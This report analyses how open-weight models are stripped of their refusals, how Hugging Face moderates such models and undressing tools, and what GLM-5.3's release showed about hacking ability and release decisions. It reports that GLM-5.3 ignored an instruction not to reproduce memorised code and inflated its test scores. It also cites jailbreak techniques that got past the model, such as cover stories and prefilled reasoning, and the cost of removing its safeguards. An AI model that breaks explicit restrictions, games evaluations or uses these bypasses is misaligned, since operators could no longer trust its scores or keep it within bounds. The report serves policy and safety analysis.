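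This is fairly convincing for 2023 and 2024, because the models that people could run at home were weak and criminals had ample time to try them. It is much less convincing for 2026, because models that can carry out long attacks are new and investigations take time. Investigators would also struggle to recognize such an attack. Google linked one phishing kit to an AI coding service because the kit still used that service's software and image hosting, but code from a private model may contain no such clue.

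Saxe concludes that the best response is to get powerful AI to defenders quickly, even if some attackers gain access to it too. His argument does not depend on how many past attacks involved stripped models, because defenders will need to fix the same security flaws whether the attacker uses a stripped model, a stolen key to Claude or no AI at all.

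## Hugging Face: what a model hub allows and removes

Hugging Face bans models designed for hacking, but that rule does not clearly cover a model that has only had its refusals removed. In October 2026 the company removed one stripped model advertised for cyberattacks and left similar ones online. Copies often remain on other accounts after such removals. Action against the few accounts that make most of the copies would affect more of them, but it could also take down thousands of ordinary models.

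### The written rules

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by October 2026.

The clauses most relevant to stripped models ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy also bans terrorist content, any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content made without explicit consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. None of these clauses mentions refusals.

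A clause in Hugging Face's policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, lets the company moderate other content as machine learning advances. Hugging Face could therefore start removing stripped models without rewriting the policy.

That clause calls consent "a core value", an idea Hugging Face explained in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). Consent is a good test for a file that reproduces somebody's face, because that person could agree or refuse. It is little help with a text model that will write ransomware, because nobody can identify or ask the ransomware's future victims.

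Before uploading anything, users must also take steps to reduce the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing all of a model's refusals does roughly the opposite. However, ConductAtlas' index describes this duty as one for Australian users, so it may not bind most people who strip models.

### Reports, sanctions and gated downloads

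Anyone can report a model through a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion. This makes the process transparent, but it could deter a woman who finds a file for generating sexual images of her, because her complaint would draw attention to it. In July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company how people depicted in this way can notify it.

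The company also acts on private reports. In one case, a staff member posting as no-mad in *🚩 Report* flagged a Space (a small application that visitors can run in their browser) because its gallery contained prohibited content. The owner could still edit the page, and the staff member offered to reinstate it once the owner removed the material or added safeguards.

Sanctions range from ranking content lower to deleting it and closing the account. For models that users flag as high-risk, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes steps in between, such as gating the download or asking the owner to make the model private. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified outside dispute-settlement body.

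On a gated page, users must accept conditions before downloading the files. This is much weaker than vetted access, because anyone can accept a condition and ignore it. An uploader who advertises how rarely a model refuses also has little reason to turn people away.

### Missing refusals or harmful purpose

Because the hacking rule uses the word "designed", it depends on a model's purpose, which is often unclear for a stripped model. The ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code may be broader. Read literally, it might cover any model that can program, since ransomware also uses ordinary code for encrypting files. Hugging Face evidently interprets the ban more narrowly, because a literal reading would require it to delete most of its coding models.

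Moderators could check the uploader's description of a model. This is quick, and a description such as "built for attacks" is evidence of intent. But the uploader can change the description in a minute without changing the model. The users who re-uploaded likeness files banned by Civitai did something similar by naming them "Test model" and the like.

The training data would be better evidence. Training a model on working malware gives it a new ability, while abliterating it only removes refusals. However, many uploaders do not say how they modified the model.

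Moderators could also give the model harmful requests and see whether it refuses. That would catch a mislabeled model, but a base model that never had refusal training could fail the test too, and a model stripped for attacks might give the same answers as one stripped for writing crime novels. A hub that wants to allow some models that don't refuse therefore needs other evidence of their purpose.

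### One removal and several similar models

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its title. An account called Audnai had uploaded it. On 11 November Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3. That version was gated, and Audnai claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

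If the title was the reason for the October removal, the two decisions are at least consistent with a rule about purpose, because the surviving version's title did not say it was for attacks. But an uploader could then satisfy the rule by leaving a few words out of the title.

Even that explanation doesn't cover other uploads. Stokel-Walker found several models still online, including versions of DeepSeek V4.1, that their makers openly marketed for offensive hacking. The makers of another GLM-5.3 copy advertised that in their tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types). That claim seems at least as clear a breach as the removed model's title.

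Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the inconsistency. It may act mainly on reports, and may have received one about Audnai's model but not the others. Its moderators may also hesitate over the word "offensive", which security professionals use for authorized testing as well as attacks. Whatever the reason, uploaders can't tell from these decisions what the rule allows.

### Tools that undress people

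The rules are clearer for sexual images of real people, but enforcement has been patchy. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who offered more than a dozen files for making fake nudes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The file names showed that they were meant for a pornographic image model, and none of the files had an age check.

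These files broke the ban on sexual content made without consent, and no security tester needs them. A year earlier, 404 Media had already found more than 5,000 likeness files from Civitai on the hub. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that they were still up more than a week later. Hugging Face removed some files after these investigations, but most of the uploaders Transformer had identified kept their accounts.

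In July, the European nonprofit AI Forensics examined Spaces and found a larger problem. A Space runs on a server, so people can use it without technical skill or hardware of their own. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, report that seven of the nine leading image-editing models they tried would undress a woman in an AI-generated picture when asked plainly. They also had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce pictures or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the results for prohibited content, and none checked the request.

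To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They received 1,081 different requests in a week. About 73% were sexual, and most of those were requests to undress or sexualize the person in the photo. Of the sexual requests, 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor.

The sexual share of all image editing is probably lower than 73%. ChatGPT and Gemini will edit an ordinary photo but refuse to undress someone, so people with sexual requests have more reason to look for a Space. The 53 requests are still just as serious, and the researchers had not advertised their Spaces as sexual.

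According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face has acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but said it could not technically filter requests or results across its platform. This is partly plausible, because each Space is a separate program and one filter might not fit them all. But the company could require every Space that generates images to include a checker. Stable Diffusion already comes with one, and most of the few Spaces that check their images use it. Hugging Face can also switch off a Space it hosts, which immediately stops people from using it there. Deleting a file, however, doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded it.

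### GitHub, Ollama and ModelScope

GitHub bans AI projects that are designed to make, or that encourage people to make, child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Its moderators consider context, including how the maker configured and marketed the project. A project with a neutral title could therefore still be banned if its settings show that it is meant for one of these uses.

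GitHub is more tolerant of hacking tools. It accepts "dual-use" security code, which can serve both attackers and defenders, and assumes that people who post it mean well. It may restrict such code to disrupt an ongoing attack, but only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. GitHub reasons that published attack code teaches defenders more than it helps attackers. This policy is consistent with 10a Labs' finding that GitHub hosts hacking tools built on uncensored models.

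Hugging Face's written policy is stricter than GitHub's because it bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. The difference is smaller in practice, since some attack models remain on Hugging Face.

Ollama offers the uncensored model Dolphin in its own library and has promoted uncensored models on its blog. The library is separate from Hugging Face, so a model deleted from one can remain on the other.

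Files that disappear from an American hub could also move to a Chinese one, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. 10a Labs did not include ModelScope in its count, so those figures don't show whether ModelScope removes stripped models more or less often than Hugging Face.

### What the hub earns and what Nvidia may change

Hugging Face stores public models for free. It offers free and paid accounts, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. In June 2026 its chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced that annualized revenue had passed $100 million, according to Transformer.

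Stripped models can't account for much of this income. They make up about 0.2% of the models on the hub, so if every model brought in the same amount, their share would be roughly $200,000 a year. The true figure could be lower, because many of the uploaders are hobbyists who may pay nothing. Hugging Face would lose little income by removing these models, but it would have to pay moderators and might lose goodwill among developers who distrust central control.

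Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for about 129 times that annual revenue. Huang promised that the hub would stay open to models "from every model builder" and would not require Nvidia's chips. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but his announcement did not mention stripped models.

The purchase could make moderation stricter or looser. Nvidia can easily afford more moderators and testing, and its size makes it an obvious target for regulators. But it earns money when people run open models on its chips, whether or not those models refuse anything. Nvidia has put more than 500 of its own models on the hub, so it will also have to decide what to do when users strip the safeguards from them.

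### What the law requires of hosts

The main laws on AI tools and hosts in this area concern sexual images. None of the laws described here bans a text model merely because it no longer refuses requests.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act generally protects a host from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, but the host must act once it does know. This rule works for an illegal picture but is less useful against a stripped text model, because the model itself may be legal even if some of its answers would not be.

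A 2024 directive requires EU countries to criminalise publishing AI-manipulated sexual images of people without their consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that changes to the AI Act would also prohibit AI systems that are designed to make such images or lack reasonable safeguards against them. The ban extends to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and it was due to apply from 2 December, subject to formal adoption by the member states' governments in the Council.

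*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) raises the objection that the ban targets apps while the tools sit "upstream" on the hub. The rule about reasonable safeguards might still apply to someone who publishes an undressing Space. It is less clear whether it applies to Hugging Face, which supplies the platform but usually did not write the program. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, has already referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

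Britain has gone furthest in targeting the tools themselves. In February 2025 the government announced that it would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Making or sharing sexual images of adults without their consent is already illegal. By June 2026, according to Transformer, Parliament had also passed a ban on distributing tools for making such images, but the ban had not yet taken effect.

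The word "designed" matters in these laws for the same reason it does in Hugging Face's policy. It clearly covers a model trained on abuse images. It is much less clear whether it covers a general image model that could produce such images but that its maker intended for other uses.

In the United States, sharing sexual images without consent is illegal, and some states also ban making them, but Transformer found no explicit federal ban on distributing tools for making them. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove synthetic sexual images, as jitendra.co notes. Platforms have 48 hours after a valid request. A victim could use the law to get a sample picture removed from a model's page, but the model itself could stay. American platforms must also report child sexual abuse material they find.

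### Whether removal works

10a Labs argues that deleting a stripped original does little, because other accounts hold an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each one. Its example is the repackager Triangle104, whose 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face sometime after early March 2026. 10a Labs does not report who removed them or why.

The example is weaker than it looks because 10a Labs says that Triangle104's models persist elsewhere but not how many do. Popular ones almost certainly do, since several repackagers tend to copy the same originals. But an obscure one may have had no other compressed version, so its removal would have mattered to people who can't compress a model themselves. Counting how many of the 936 models are still available in a similar form would be a simple way to measure what a removal achieves.

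Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks availability matters even though criminals could strip models themselves. He told Stokel-Walker that a freely available stripped model is "a natural magnet for the bad guys", and that offering one to everyone is different from a determined criminal making their own. He wants a conversation with Hugging Face about its hosting. He also accepts that security professionals can use these models to investigate flaws (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*).

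His argument is stronger for large models than for small ones, partly because of the cost of distributing them. Suppose that sending a gigabyte over the internet costs a host $0.02. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, so 1,000 downloads would cost $80, which a volunteer could pay. A model in the 3-trillion-parameter class takes up about 1,500 gigabytes:

1,000 × 1,500 × $0.02 = $30,000

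Hugging Face currently covers that cost for uploaders. If it stopped, volunteers could share the cost through peer-to-peer networks, in which downloaders send pieces of the file to one another. But such downloads depend on enough people staying connected and are harder to find than a page on a well-known site.

Removing the repackagers' copies would have the widest effect on small models. Three accounts made half of these copies, and one of them, Triangle104, is already gone. RichardErkhov's account has more than 26,000 models, but only 364 are copies of stripped ones, so closing it would remove about 70 ordinary models for every stripped one. Deleting only the 364 would avoid this, but it would take more work, and the owner could upload them again.

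Lawful users of stripped models would lose access too. 10a Labs notes that businesses and hobbyists depend on the same repackagers, so any action against those repackagers affects both groups, whatever their intentions. Venice.ai's customers could still use its hosted models, but someone who runs the commissioned Dolphin model at home probably relies on a volunteer's copy.

An autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) recounts that staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, which refused to process the malicious material. The guide recommends that security teams prepare an open model on their own machines before they need one. This is a strong argument for open models, but not necessarily for stripped ones, since an ordinary open model may refuse less of this work than a closed service does.

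Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of stripped models outweigh the risks. She also says that nobody can control a model after its release, according to 何. If so, removing a model weeks later is too late to stop the people most determined to get it, and checks before publication would do more good.

Such checks look feasible, since uploads of stripped models and their copies peaked at 1,077 a month in early 2026, or about 36 a day. Hugging Face could run a short automated test on each upload with a label such as "abliterated", and on a sample of the others. Some uploaders would drop the label, but that would make their models harder for casual users to find.

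The company would still have to decide what to do with a model that failed. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how abliteration works, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." He favors a middle course between models that only their developers control and models with almost no limits left. As he describes it, researchers would look for ways to customize a model without removing all its safeguards.

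A hub could encourage this by treating partial changes differently from complete ones. It might list a model that discusses sex or politics freely but still refuses to help with weapons, and require proof of identity for one that refuses nothing. Security testers could still get the unrestricted model by identifying themselves. People who object to anyone choosing which refusals to keep would reject this policy, and some would move their files to another site. Even so, it would make the least restricted models harder to get for people who are merely curious or acting on impulse.

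## GLM-5.3: a release delayed for safety work, then stripped and sold

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was unusually good at hacking, and held back its weights for two weeks of safety work. The delay gave some defenders a short head start. Within days of the weights' release, people had stripped out the model's refusals and a startup was selling access to an altered version. Anthropic, a competitor, later estimated that an experienced team could remove the refusals for about $1,200.

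### The two-week hold

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company planned to publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected partners could use the model in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

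Z.ai said it protected against misuse by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's activity and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the effects of the training. Z.ai also wanted to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce that only on its own service, because the weights contain whatever abilities the model has. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company accepted that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

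Ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 before the two-week hold ended. 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* reports that Z.ai opened the model to programmers on 19 August, though the company could still block their requests or close their accounts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI during the hold, adds that Z.ai had already released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic later found that Flash could turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, so some of the worrying ability was public before the hold ended.

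The full model's weights came out at the end of August under a license that permits commercial use. Abliteration.ai was selling its stripped version by 31 August, 17 days after the announcement. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) says that altered copies were online within days. Hugging Face removed one of them in October.

### Where the hacking ability came from

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 came entirely from later training, which rewarded the model for completing long tasks in simulated workspaces. Z.ai deliberately included tasks that rewarded finding security flaws.

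An attacker who finds a flaw in a program still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner did not intend. ExploitBench measures how well models write exploits. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can.

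Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had mainly wanted the model to find flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the jump in its ability to exploit them as unintended.

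A developer can therefore change a model's hacking ability late in training, long after choosing the base model's training text. Leaving out the security tasks would probably have made GLM-5.3 less useful to attackers, even after stripping. It would also have made the model less useful to defenders, who often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

### How close it came to the best closed models

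When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it emphasized the model's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in code and confirm them. Z.ai reported 83.8% for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards that only vetted organizations can use. Mythos 5 was still well ahead at developing attacks, completing 247 tasks in six hours while GLM-5.3 completed 130.

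Three outside groups then published their own results: CAISI on 17 September, Anthropic on 29 September and the AI security company Irregular in late October.

| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench score | 54.4% | 78.0% for Mythos 5 |
| CAISI | ExploitBench score, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% for the best US result |
| CAISI | ExploitGym, another test of building exploits | 9.4% | 44.4% for the best US result |
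| Anthropic | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Hijacking open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Best open-weight result it had recorded |

Anthropic's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 was nearly level with Mythos Preview, a leading American model, while CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before its study, so a model that matched it in late summer was also some months behind, which makes the two findings closer than they seem. The difference of six exploits in 410 attempts is too small to show whether GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview is better.

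The groups also scored ExploitBench differently. Vonk explains that CAISI gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. This is why the same model could score 61.1% in one study and about 12% in the other.

Irregular's work is a reason to distrust some of the other scores. In one test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed. CyberGym uses known flaws, so memory may have raised scores there too. Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models, so the ranking may not change much.

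An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour on the project. The model found several flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The flaws were previously unknown, so memory is a poor explanation for the result. Anthropic reported them to the browser's maintainer. Building the Chrome attack with Flash took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

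Irregular also told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. This should worry lawful buyers. Security testers have permission to attack only certain systems, and a model that violates one explicit restriction may also attack systems outside the test.

### Getting past the refusals

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. According to Vonk, telling the model it was in an authorized exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time, and a stripped copy complied every time.

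Claude models refused when Anthropic's researchers tried the cover story on them. The other two techniques are impossible with Claude, because Anthropic doesn't let customers write the model's reasoning or edit its weights. Only the 64% figure, therefore, directly compares the two companies' refusals. The higher figures mostly show what publishing weights makes possible, and a more carefully trained open model might have done no better.

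Anthropic needed about 2,200 GPU-hours to strip GLM-5.3 of its safeguards, which cost roughly $4,400. This cut the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%. A footnote gives a lower estimate of $1,200 for a team with previous experience, which would need closer to 600 GPU-hours.

Both prices work out to $2 per GPU-hour, an ordinary rental price, but the estimate also depends on the figure of 600 GPU-hours. A machine with eight GPUs would take 75 hours, or just over three days, to do that much work. That fits the time between the weights' release and Abliteration.ai's launch, although a company with more machines could have worked faster.

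Stripping the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 cost about $2.50 in 2024. The estimate for GLM-5.3, which is about 11 times as large, is $1,200, or 480 times as much. That is still a minor expense for a business. Renting an eight-GPU machine for a month at $2 per GPU-hour costs nearly ten times as much, so a company that hosts the stripped model soon spends more on running it than on altering it.

The stripped copy did as well as the original on science questions, much as smaller stripped models had in earlier experiments. This result does not show whether the copy would carry out a long attack equally well.

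Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. The study says the model's safeguards are not "meaningful", which is fair if a meaningful safeguard is one that users cannot remove after downloading the model. But as Vonk points out, the study doesn't mention that Z.ai spent two weeks on the safeguards.

Anthropic's interest seems to have affected its emphasis more than its measurements. CAISI, which does not sell models, also found GLM-5.3 to be "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". It had already warned in its report on GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can get around the model's safeguards. The other side of the dispute has interests too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States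 to develop more open models, and his company sells the chips that run them.

### What a stripped copy adds

Irregular used the official release of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the tasks in the 13 attack scenarios. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks. Both models seem to have reacted to signs of bad intent in the wording, which an attacker can leave out.

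Stripping therefore matters less for hacking with GLM-5.3 than the sale of stripped versions might suggest. An attacker who describes a job neutrally may get what they need from the official weights. Even when the purpose is obvious, a cover story that works 64% of the time would have about a 95% chance of working at least once in three independent tries (1 − 0.36³). The real chance is lower, because a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again.

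Customers who pay for a stripped version don't have to reword and retry requests, which is useful in automated work. They also get answers on subjects that are hard to describe neutrally. But if a model hub deleted every stripped copy of GLM-5.3 and kept the original, most of the model's hacking ability would still be available there.

### Z.ai's case for defenders

Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. It argued that a few closed-model companies should not control the best defensive tools, and that small security teams and free-software maintainers need them too.

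The company had some evidence that its models help defenders. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that since GLM-5.2, Z.ai had worked with more than ten security teams, including ones from Tsinghua University and Tencent. Together they found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. The severity of the flaws is less clear, since Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high, while 吕 describes 1,097 as medium or high. Z.ai also offered to have its models scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

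Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws, so defenders can find many flaws without a public release. However, Anthropic chose those partners. A small project outside the program has to hope that one of them examines its code, whereas anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a stronger example for Z.ai, because staff investigated it with GLM-5.2 after closed models had refused to help. An organization under attack may have no time to apply for vetted access.

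Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers, but they disagree with Z.ai about whether that justifies giving attackers the model. The answer depends partly on timing. Both sides can use such a model to find flaws quickly, but defenders must then write a fix and get everyone to install it.

### Lambert's reply and the missing attacks

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, responded to Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), he argued that the weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

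His point counts against predictions of an immediate surge in attacks. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If GLM-5.3 had made major attacks easy for many people, some would probably have been careless enough to get caught.

The observation is weaker evidence about small numbers of skilled attackers. Victims often discover a break-in months later, and someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. Suppose that within the first month or so investigators could identify the model behind only one attack in 20. If criminals had carried out ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3, there would still be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that nobody had traced any of them to it.

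In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The attack came before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so it does not contradict Lambert, but it shows that some people already had the motive and skill to use such a model.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also cites reassuring tests of Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, by American and British government institutes. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. But this result is weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, since GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the same test and built complete exploits for Anthropic.

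### What the delay achieved

The official model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. The extra two weeks of safety work may have improved its refusals, but the effect can't be measured without results from before the delay. The refusals still affect people who make plainly criminal requests through Z.ai's own service or a download of the official version. Anyone willing to look for a stripped copy could avoid them within days.

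The partners had a two-week head start, which is enough time to find flaws but often not enough to repair them. Researchers who report a security flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to fix it. Anthropic's partners, by contrast, had several months with Mythos Preview before a model of similar ability was free to download.

Defenders already get some warning because open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and another leading open model performed about as well on hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A two-week delay lengthens a gap of that size by roughly a tenth.

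A short delay can be more useful if outsiders test the model in the meantime. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out before the weights, which cannot be recalled once released, so anyone worried about the model could read an independent assessment first. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out almost three weeks after that model's weights.

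Testing before release makes the most difference if a bad result can change the plan. Z.ai announced an approximate release date along with the hold, which suggests it had already decided to publish. A developer could instead say in advance which findings would lead it to wait longer or release a less capable version.

Z.ai could also have checked how long the model's refusals would last. Anthropic used 2,200 GPU-hours to strip the model, which would take about eleven and a half days on one eight-GPU machine, less than the length of the delay.

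## What the market implies for open-release decisions

Once an open-weight model is public, its refusals stop only people who won't remove them or find a stripped copy, and the market keeps shrinking that group. Developers deciding whether to publish weights should therefore judge a model by what it can do without its refusals. A release is easiest to defend when similar stripped models are already available, and hardest when the new model, once stripped, would be far more dangerous than any of them.

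### How much harm refusals prevent

A simple formula gives the harm that refusal training prevents in an open release:

harm prevented = would-be misusers × share who will neither strip the model nor get a stripped copy × expected harm from each

The table applies it to an imaginary model that always refuses harmful requests until someone strips it. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Would-be misusers | Share the refusals stop | Expected harm from each | Harm prevented |
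|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only experts can strip the model | 1,000 | 95% | $2,000 | $1.9 million |
| Anyone can download a stripped copy | 1,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $1 million |
| A host also sells access for $20 a month | 1,000 | 15% | $2,000 | $300,000 |

In the first row, 50 people have the skill to strip the model. Free copies make the stripped model available to anyone with a suitable computer and some patience, and a hosted service requires neither. Twenty dollars won't deter somebody who expects to make hundreds from a scam. In the last row, refusals still stop 150 people, who might not know about such services or might not want to leave a payment record.

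Nobody has measured the real shares, which probably vary a lot with the crime and the size of the model. But stripped copies can only lower the share, and a lower share means that better refusals prevent less harm. Raising the official model's refusal rate from 90% to 99% would prevent another $171,000 of harm in the first row but only $27,000 in the last.

Even $27,000 may be too high, because the people refusals still stop are probably less determined than the others and would do less harm on average. There are exceptions, such as a teenager in a crisis or an angry person acting on impulse, whom a refusal might usefully delay. These cases are a good reason to include refusal training, but they don't make it safe to release a model that would be very dangerous without it.

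### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm expected with a release minus the harm expected without it. Suppose that the 850 people in the last row who can get a stripped model already use an older one, and that each causes $2,000 of harm with it. A slightly better model would raise this to $2,100. Total harm after the release would be about $1.8 million, but the marginal risk would be much smaller:

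850 × ($2,100 − $2,000) = $85,000

The existing market weakens the case against releasing one more similar model, because most of the harm would happen even if the developer kept the weights private.

The market has the opposite effect when a model is far more capable than its predecessors. If the new model raised the harm from each person to $6,000, the marginal risk would be 850 × $4,000, or $3.4 million. Without free copies and hosts, only the 50 experts could use the stripped model, and the marginal risk would be $200,000. Volunteers and companies have built a distribution system that can bring a dangerous new model to many people within days.

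The main weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Ten releases that each raised the harm by 5% would together raise it by 63%, or about $1.1 million in the invented example, yet no single release would add more than about $132,000. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns of this accumulation and recommends that developers also consider absolute risk.

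Something similar happened with hacking in the summer of 2026, although the steps were larger. CAISI scored GLM-5.2, a June release, at 21.4% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3, whose weights came out about six weeks later, scored 32% in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.3 followed a month later and scored 61.1%, which CAISI reported as the best of three attempts. The best open-weight score nearly tripled in about eleven weeks.

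Comparing an open release with the best closed models understates its risk, because attackers may prefer a somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors. All three models were still behind the best closed ones, so a developer using that baseline could have said that none of the releases advanced the state of the art.

### Testing the model without its refusals

A developer can assume that anyone who wants to misuse a model will get a stripped copy, and ask whether releasing it would still be acceptable. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss. Its researchers imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million who could retrain the model but could not build a similar one from scratch.

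OpenAI researchers first trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions for biology, and trained it on 264 competition puzzles for hacking.

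OpenAI rates a model's biological danger as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had already rated o3, one of its closed models, below High. The hostile version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the hostile version did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

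The hacking training achieved little. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model often managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches. No version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

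OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the hostile versions did not reach High in either field, and the company released the model.

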